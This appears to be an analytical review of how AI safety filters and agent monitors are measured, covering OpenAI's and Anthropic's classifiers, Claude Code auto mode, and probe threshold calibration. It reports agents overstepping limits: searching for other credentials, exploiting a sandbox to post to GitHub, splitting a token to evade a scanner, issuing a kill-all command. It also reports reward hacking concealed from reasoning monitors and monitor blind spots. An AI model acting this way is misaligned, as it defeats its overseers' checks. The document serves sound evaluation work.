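Scoring prompts and replies separately is better than reporting a single flag rate, because the first row covers threats and the second covers harmful output. The system was slightly better on replies, while the Iris Cyber Probe was slightly better on prompts. The overall figure is higher than both, so a conversation presumably counted as caught if either its prompt or its reply raised an alarm. If so, checking prompts as well as replies added five points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity, where the system tended to miss both the prompt and the reply in the same conversation.

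These figures come from a deliberately difficult test set of borderline production cases, conversations chosen by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. They don't estimate the share of harmful conversations the system catches in ordinary use.

OpenAI gives no precision alongside these results, so they don't show how many harmless replies the system would block. They also don't give separate recall for the two tiers, which an engineer would need in order to improve the system. For a cascade of this kind,

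overall recall = share escalated × share of those blocked

where both shares refer to harmful cases. An overall recall of 80.6% could mean that the topic classifier escalates 98% of harmful cases and the reasoner catches 82% of those. It could also mean that the topic classifier escalates only 85% and the reasoner catches 95%. The first system needs a better reasoner and the second needs a broader topic classifier.

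OpenAI tests the models' own refusals separately, with the filters switched off. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, so its training failed on 5.7%. If the filter missed 10.3% of harmful replies here too, as in its own test, and its misses were unrelated to Sol's failures, about 0.6% of these prompts would produce a harmful reply that got through. If the filter missed every harmful reply Sol wrote, the figure would be 5.7%. OpenAI trains the model and the filters separately to make their errors less alike, but two separate scores can't show how well this works. Measuring the filter's recall on harmful replies that Sol actually wrote would test it directly.

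An outside test of Astra by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came closer to measuring the whole system. SecureBio sent harmful and harmless biology requests to a version with safeguards and counted both blocked and evasive replies as refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol, an increase that recall alone would not show.

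SecureBio counts a refusal by the model and a block by the filter as equally good, which is right for judging the service but doesn't show which of the two stopped a request. The requests that got through are also not all equally serious, since SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that the risk of such replies varied widely.

OpenAI also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of earlier models. This is a form of flag rate, and it could have risen because the filters catch more attacks, cover more borderline work or make more mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

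### Anthropic's narrower biology filter

Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Fable 5 but made the switch automatic. When a biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The classifier can fire because the user asked for restricted work or because Fable began to produce harmful output, so the user sees the same "fallback" in both cases.

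Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

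The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how many original flags were on harmless work. For every 1,000 fallbacks before the update, about 150 would remain. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. If it still catches nearly all of that material, no more than about 15% of the original fallbacks involved anything Anthropic still wants to block. The true share would be lower, because the new filter also flags a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

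Part of the change came from redefining what the classifier should block. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail and then retrained the classifier on new examples. A question about a blood test, which the launch version treated as something to block, was now supposed to be answered. The number of fallbacks could therefore fall by 85% without any change in how many people were seeking weapons or how well Fable resisted them.

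Whether the narrower filter is as safe depends on what was in the other 850 fallbacks. As Anthropic points out, skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a filter that blocks nearly all biology will stop many of those tasks too. Some of the flags that looked needless may therefore have caught disguised threats. The announcement shows a large benefit to users, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for either version, so it is unknown how many more threats, if any, the narrower filter misses.

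Like AGRI's reminder, a fallback makes a false alarm less harmful than a refusal would. A student whose question goes to Opus 5 still gets an answer, but a fallback may be little better than a refusal for a professional biologist who needs Fable's full ability.

### Targets, metrics and missing numbers

The table lists what each filter is meant to detect, how its developer or an outside tester scored it, and what additional measurement would most help link its alarms to actual failures.

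| System | Target | Published metric | Missing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pair | Threat for the input classifier, failure of the model's training for the output classifier | 0.38% of traffic refused | Refusals caused by each classifier |
| Anthropic's 2026 cascade | Either event, with one alarm for both | 0.05% of traffic flagged; 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Share of flagged exchanges that Claude would have refused anyway |
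| Google's selected Gemini probe | Threat | 0.7–11.5% of harmless requests flagged; 2.4–42.5% of attacks missed | Share of missed attacks that Gemini would have answered |
| OpenAI's topic classifier | Subject matter, which is neither event | Recall only in combination with the safety reasoner | Its own recall and precision |
| OpenAI's two tiers together, GPT-5.6 | Harmful prompts and harmful replies, scored separately | Overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity | Precision, and recall on harmful replies that the model actually wrote |
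| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Failure of the whole system | 82.9% of harmful biology requests refused; 95.3% of harmless ones allowed | Share of refusals due to each layer |
| Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 | Either event, with one fallback for both | About 85% fewer fallbacks after the update | Miss rate before and after the update |

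## How monitors of deployed agents have been scored

When a model acts through tools, the failure is an action, such as deleting files or uploading a report to a public site. The threats are also more varied than in chat. An attacker may have planted an instruction in a web page, but an agent may also find a password it was not meant to use or a safety check it could skip to finish sooner. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, with no attacker involved, started searching configuration files for other credentials.

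Whether an action counts as a failure also depends on what the user allowed. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared remote repository. Deleting the remote branches would have been routine if the user had asked for that, but the user may have meant only the local copies. A monitor of conduct therefore has to compare the action with the request.

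### Two checks in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its older default mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with two automated checks.

The first check is a probe that scans what the agent's tools return, including files, web pages and command output. If the material looks like an injection, the system passes it to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request, much as AGRI does. The second check is a classifier that judges a proposed action before it runs and can block it. In the original design, the classifier is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

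The probe is a presence detector. The classifier is closer to a failure detector, because a correct block means that the agent has already chosen a dangerous action. By then the model's training has failed, though the system as a whole has not. Anthropic lists four possible causes of such an action: an overeager agent, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, an injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier treats all four the same way, while the probe can detect only injections.

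The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It is not given the tool results, because they could contain injected text, or the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it was not given the messages authorising them.

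The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step. The table shows the error rates before and after this second stage.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
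| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage dismisses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions and 4% of those on data theft. Anthropic gives no error rates for the probe.

The 17% miss rate is for the failures that matter most in ordinary use, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

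In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, an error that better recognition of dangerous commands would not fix. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

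### What blocked actions and skipped checks can hide

Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may be mistakes even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If one in 1,000 actions reaching the classifier is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions, only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. These false alarms matter less than they would for a filter that ends the conversation. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to one retry.

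The same arithmetic applies to a figure from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions contained at least one block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a false block, so Gusto's figure could arise even if none of the actions were dangerous.

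Auto mode's classifier also doesn't check the agent's edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them through version control. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent benchmark in which agents often edited files or ran short scripts to get the same result when the expected command-line tool was missing. Of the actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that skipped the classifier, and the benchmark counted them as misses. Its tasks had deliberately ambiguous permissions, so the share in everyday coding could be much lower.

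### The comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published a study comparing it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

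The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the full two-by-two table of their decisions.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

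Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier had failed. They also showed alarm fatigue. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change.

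The study tests only the approval step. Researchers supplied the dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often Claude proposes one. It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. The testers probably did better than random, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but those users were different people doing different work.

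Two features of the design probably favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval wouldn't hurt them and they knew less about what a command might destroy. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's main weakness is judging whether the user has consented when their wording is vague. The study is good evidence that auto mode beats approving commands out of habit, but much weaker evidence that it beats an engineer's careful review of a change to a production database. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes of that kind.

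### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm that had occurred in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

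This comes closer than the tester study to measuring failure of the whole system, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so we can't tell which mode is safer overall without knowing how often each mode's sessions were flagged. As a hypothetical example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

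### What each check adds against injections

A system that pairs a scanner for incoming injections with a check on outgoing actions is a kind of *agent firewall*. For an injection to do harm in auto mode, two things have to go wrong:

P(attack succeeds) = P(injection hijacks the agent) × P(classifier allows the action given a hijack)

The probe's warning can reduce the first probability, and the classifier determines the second. To measure what each contributes, a tester would run the same attacks with no checks, with the probe alone, with the classifier alone and with both.

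Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that covers the first and last of these. It used 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, each run ten times. A successful attack would have led to harm such as fraud or the theft of credentials. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. If those were the same three models and each faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could have prevented only those two, so the test is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks but very weak evidence about the checks.

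The same test could show a larger effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Sol had full access through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 69%. The test isn't a fair ranking of the full products, because the attackers had developed the scenarios against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and the test left out safeguards built into each company's own browser tools. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

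Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the test didn't depend on an agent being tricked. After Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report whether the improved classifier also blocked more harmless actions.

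### Alerts from OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads only finished sessions, so it can discover a failure but can't prevent it. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and sends suspicious sessions to people for review. OpenAI says the monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

Tarre reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million sessions, that would be about one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. Many of the alerts came from people deliberately testing the system, but OpenAI did not say how many. Ordinary work would have caused 100 alerts if tests caused 900, or 700 if tests caused 300, so estimates of the rate of real misconduct could differ sevenfold.

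The absence of top-severity alerts could mean either that no such failure happened or that the monitor missed it. High coverage doesn't rule out a miss, because a monitor can read a session and still misjudge it. OpenAI's main evidence about misses is that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. This evidence is stronger the more reports there were. A monitor that catches only three-quarters of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all of them if there were ten, but almost no chance if there were 100.

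Even a long list of employee reports would cover only the failures that employees noticed. Both colleagues and monitors can more easily spot an agent that openly deletes somebody's files than one that quietly weakens a test. The deliberate tests could give a better estimate because the testers know how many bad sessions they created. The share of those sessions that the monitor flagged would be its recall on that kind of misconduct.

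### Failures spread over many actions

By July 2026, OpenAI had seen failures that checking actions one at a time could easily miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Researchers gave it a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, though the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up instead.

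In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the complete token did not appear in the text the scanner read. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model said in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

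OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, it can pause the session and ask the user to look. Unlike a review after the session, the monitor can therefore stop a failure midway.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of replays or misses. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat the misconduct, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without misconduct is therefore no evidence that the monitor would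 have caught the original misconduct.

The severity ratings also depend on whether they describe what the model tried to do or what happened. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out and never ran. An operator assessing the damage can reasonably call this minor, but when judging the monitor, it counts as a missed and potentially destructive action, because only luck prevented the damage.

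OpenAI expanded its monitoring again a month later, after an unreleased model reached external systems during cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new system follows the model's reasoning token by token and also uses activation classifiers and several stages of automated investigation. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Neither the added cost nor the halt rule shows how many failures the system detects.

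### When the reasoning leaves out the failure

OpenAI's monitors benefit from reading the model's reasoning, as the case of the split token shows. But they detect written signs of misconduct there, and training can remove those signs without removing the misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google then looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

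*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning during training. A monitor that counted such words would have recorded a large improvement. But the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

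Suppose a monitor detects every hack that the model mentions and no others. Its recall would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. If hacks increased by 26%, as suspicious features did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the model was cheating more. Mentioned hacks would fall from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46.

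In a comparable run without visible reasoning during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning its shortcuts. The evidence comes from one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

A monitor of actions doesn't depend on the model's honesty in this way. Auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's explanations, so it can block a dangerous command no matter how the agent has described it. But this also means it can miss a plan that the agent has openly described if each step looks harmless. Anthropic therefore treats the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Both could still miss a shortcut that the agent never mentions and that consists of ordinary edits.

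## From a detector's score to a usable alarm

Most published results for detectors lead with an AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks cases. An operator has to choose one threshold and deal with the alarms it produces, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that any threshold will work well. Suppose one detector scores 5% of harmless cases above every attack and the other 95% below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.95, but if the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the detector catches no attacks. A second detector scores 95% of attacks above every harmless case and the other 5% below all of them. Its AUROC is also 0.95, yet it can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms.

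### Eight choices behind a monitoring claim

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied this gap in probes that monitor language models and agents. Gao argues that a claim about a monitor has a definite meaning only once the tester has fixed eight things. The table lists these eight things and Gao's choices for a test on AgentDojo.

| What to fix | Meaning | Choice for AgentDojo |
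|---|---|---|
| Target | The event or property to detect | The agent carries out the injected task |
| Observability | What a monitor without access to activations may read | The visible history, up to the injected tool result |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor produces its score | Just after the agent reads the injection, before it acts |
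| Unit | What counts as one case when counting alarms | One attack scenario, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival that the probe has to beat | A text classifier with forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate scenarios with resisted attempts |
| Cost | What the monitor and its errors cost | False alarms weighed against detections, with no price on either |

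The target comes first because the other choices depend on it. If Gao had tested for the presence of an injection, every AgentDojo case would have been positive, because the monitor produced a score only after the agent had read an injection. Without negatives, the test could not have measured a false-positive rate.

The comparator matters because a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so an ideal reader of the same text would do at least as well as the probe. A probe that beats a real text classifier may be useful, but its success isn't evidence of a hidden intention absent from the text.

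### False alarms add up over a task

A monitor that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same task, and one is enough to interrupt the user or call in a reviewer. Suppose each of n steps in a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without an alarm is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

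At p = 5%, the rate per task climbs quickly.

| Chances to alarm | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the task rate at 5% over ten independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

Real steps are rarely independent. An oddly formatted file may raise the score at every step, in which case a ten-step task is hardly more likely to set off a false alarm than a single step. At the other extreme, if no task ever gets two false alarms, a 5% rate per step means that 50% of ten-step tasks get one. A step rate of 5% is therefore compatible with any task rate from 5% to 50%. Collecting more steps won't show which rate is right, so the tester has to count the tasks that had a false alarm. Li and colleagues recommend calculating margins of error by resampling whole runs, because steps from one run tend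 to resemble each other.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, already count this way for single outputs. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a step's safety score falls below a threshold, and they measure false alarms over whole sequences. Gao adds that one user's task may contain several sequences, for example when an agent retries after an error.

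### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

A tester who wants at most 5% false alarms could score some harmless tasks and pick a level that 5% of them exceed. With few tasks, though, that level may be too low by chance. A more cautious tester takes the highest score within each task, sets the threshold at the largest of these, and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds 5% only if all m tasks happened to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless tasks, which has a probability of 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

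0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The tester therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks. The minimum is 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. In the invented service with a million requests a day, a failure detector needed a false-positive rate of about 0.002% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that the detector meets that limit would take about 150,000 harmless cases.

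With more tasks, the threshold can move down the list of scores. If it is set at the rth highest of m scores, a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1 gives an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate at any chosen confidence. With 100 tasks, Gao could use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. Counting off 5% and 10% of the scores would instead give the fifth- and tenth-highest.

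One of the two methods that Schirmer and colleagues describe needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets a tester might have drawn. By their formula, 19 safe sequences can be enough for a 5% limit. But if the threshold is set at the most extreme of 19 scores, there is about a 38% chance that the false-alarm rate in the operator's own deployment will exceed 5%.

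Even 59 tasks are only enough to set a threshold. They provide no evidence about how many target events that threshold will catch. The guarantee also holds only if the deployed tasks resemble the ones used for calibration.

### High-stakes requests

The first of Gao's four tests concerns a property of the input. It uses data from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes how they trained probes to find conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. A question about a drug dose is high-stakes however well the model answers it, even when there is no attacker. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated the stakes of every conversation from 1 to 10. The team discarded conversations rated 4 to 7, so the tests left out ambiguous cases that a working service would have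 to handle.

On six outside datasets, the chosen probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.92. When it raised false alarms on 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users. They recommend the probe as a low-compute first filter, a role in which a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable. Some of the probe's errors were crude, such as flagging a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors but not the same question without the word "emergency".

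High stakes are also an unreliable guide to misbehaviour. When the team compared GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes with deception by Llama-3.3-70B, deception rose with the stakes on some tests and showed no clear relation on others. It fell as the stakes rose on one test, where the model could conceal a possible rule violation from an auditor. In a benchmark that pressed the model to lie, the ratings tracked the pressure much more closely than they tracked the lying.

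Gao's monitor, which combined a probe with a text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.957 on this data. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, it detected 64.2% of high-stakes cases, compared with 37.8% for the text classifier alone. Its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, far below the limit, because Gao had only 69 low-stakes cases for calibration and had to set the threshold at their highest score. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. The case counts suggest that Gao tested only on the medical reports, where McKenzie and colleagues' probes had done unusually well at low false-alarm rates. The 64.2% therefore doesn't show an improvement on their 43%.

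### Predicting what a model will do

In Gao's other three tests, monitors predict whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, whether an agent in AgentDojo will carry out an injected task, and whether a web agent will fail in ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark built on business software. Refusal is an odd thing for an alarm to predict, since a predicted refusal often means that a safeguard is about to work. For each test, the table shows the monitor that combined activations with visible information.

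| Target | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Agent will carry out an injection | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Web agent will fail | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

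About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the monitor still detected 70.7% and 77.4% of refusals.

A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injection, and at the 10% setting it detected four. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the detection counts are over scenarios with up to ten attempts each. In 31 of the 38 cases, the agent also resisted the injection on at least one attempt, so the same scenario could produce both a detection and a false alarm.

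The web test had only 23 independent task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires. Gao's rule therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate was zero, but Gao does not count that as a success.

A detector that ranks better overall can give a worse alarm. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the region where false alarms stay at or below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't ready to recommend, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered detection.

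Gao also warns against comparing the rows of such a table. The tests differ in target, unit and comparator, and they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail. The 38 positive AgentDojo cases fell two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and they came from one type of attack on one small agent.

The ten attempts at each scenario represent a system that may retry a task, not an agent that runs once. The first attempts alone included only 14 injections, of which the combined monitor detected 2 (14.3%) at the 5% setting and 9 (64.3%) at the 10% setting. Depending on which one of the ten attempts was used, detection at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96%.

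### Thresholds that don't carry over

On AgentDojo, the thresholds that Gao set to limit false alarms to 10% produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. Chance probably doesn't explain the excess, because a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may have been enough to shift the scores.

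*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports a similar drift. Standard probes flagged 2% to 11% of ordinary tool outputs in new applications, using thresholds that had flagged 1% in the applications used for training. Resetting the threshold on each new application's own traffic reduced this to between 1% and 3%. An operator can reset the threshold without examples of attacks, as long as the traffic is mostly clean.

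Even in familiar applications, the choice of threshold greatly affects the workload. If 1% of tool outputs carried attacks, a standard probe with the default threshold of 0.5 would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check and catch almost every successful attack. A stricter threshold would send about 20,000 and catch 79% of successful attacks.

A threshold chosen for one trained copy of a detector may also not suit another copy. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same injection detector five times from different random starting points. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so an operator who retrains a detector and keeps the old threshold may get a very different number of alarms.

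### Which cases count as negative

A failure detector's negatives include resisted threats as well as clean cases. If w is the share of resisted threats among them,

FPR = (1 − w) × FPR on clean cases + w × FPR-S

where FPR-S is the rate on resisted threats. Take a detector that flags 0.1% of clean cases and 99% of resisted threats, as in the million-request example. Its false-positive rate depends almost entirely on the mixture.

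| Negatives in the test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Clean cases only | 0.1% |
| Clean cases and resisted threats, in the proportions of that service's traffic | 0.2% |
| Equal numbers of each | About 50% |
| Resisted threats only | 99% |

All four figures are correct. The second is the right one for estimating how many false alarms a failure detector would raise in a day, but it does not show the 99% rate on resisted threats, which a report has to give separately.

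Every negative in Gao's AgentDojo test was a resisted injection, so the false-positive rates of 18.7% to 20.0% are for resisted attacks. The rates on clean sessions could be much lower, and it would be misleading to compare Gao's figures with a false-positive rate measured on harmless documents.

Attack datasets can consist almost entirely of failed attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses attempts from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to hijack an email assistant. Its labels record how far each attempt got, including whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the attack passed the defences and whether the assistant called a tool. Only 0.814% of attempts in the first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded completely, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99% accurate at predicting success. To test whether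 a detector can recognise a threat, a researcher would have to add harmless emails, because every attempt contains one. The stage labels also help identify attacks that the assistant never retrieved, which didn't test the model's resistance.

A detector's score also depends on which clean cases it is tested against. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 when the clean cases were other moments from the attacked runs, but 0.87 when they were the same moment of the same task without the injection. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text reached 0.91 to 0.98 on the first, easier comparison.

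Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on these prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but many remained on prompts from outside sources. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, though it may not be much lower for a company whose customers are security engineers.

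### What to report for each target

A presence detector's recall on all threats can overstate or understate how useful it is against failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the separate detection test. If these models had monitored themselves, they would have missed about a quarter of their failures.

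Misses can also be less serious than they look. For four of the six models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the retrained probes missed in new applications. With Qwen3.5-9B, 8% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 49% of the caught ones. Evaluations should therefore report recall separately for successful and resisted threats.

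An evaluation of a failure detector also needs to show when the alarms came. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predict from an unfinished run whether an agent will fail at its task, which need not involve a breach of safety. They set the threshold on successful runs, aiming for false alarms on 10% of them. The monitor caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught at least 81% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, leaving little time to intervene.

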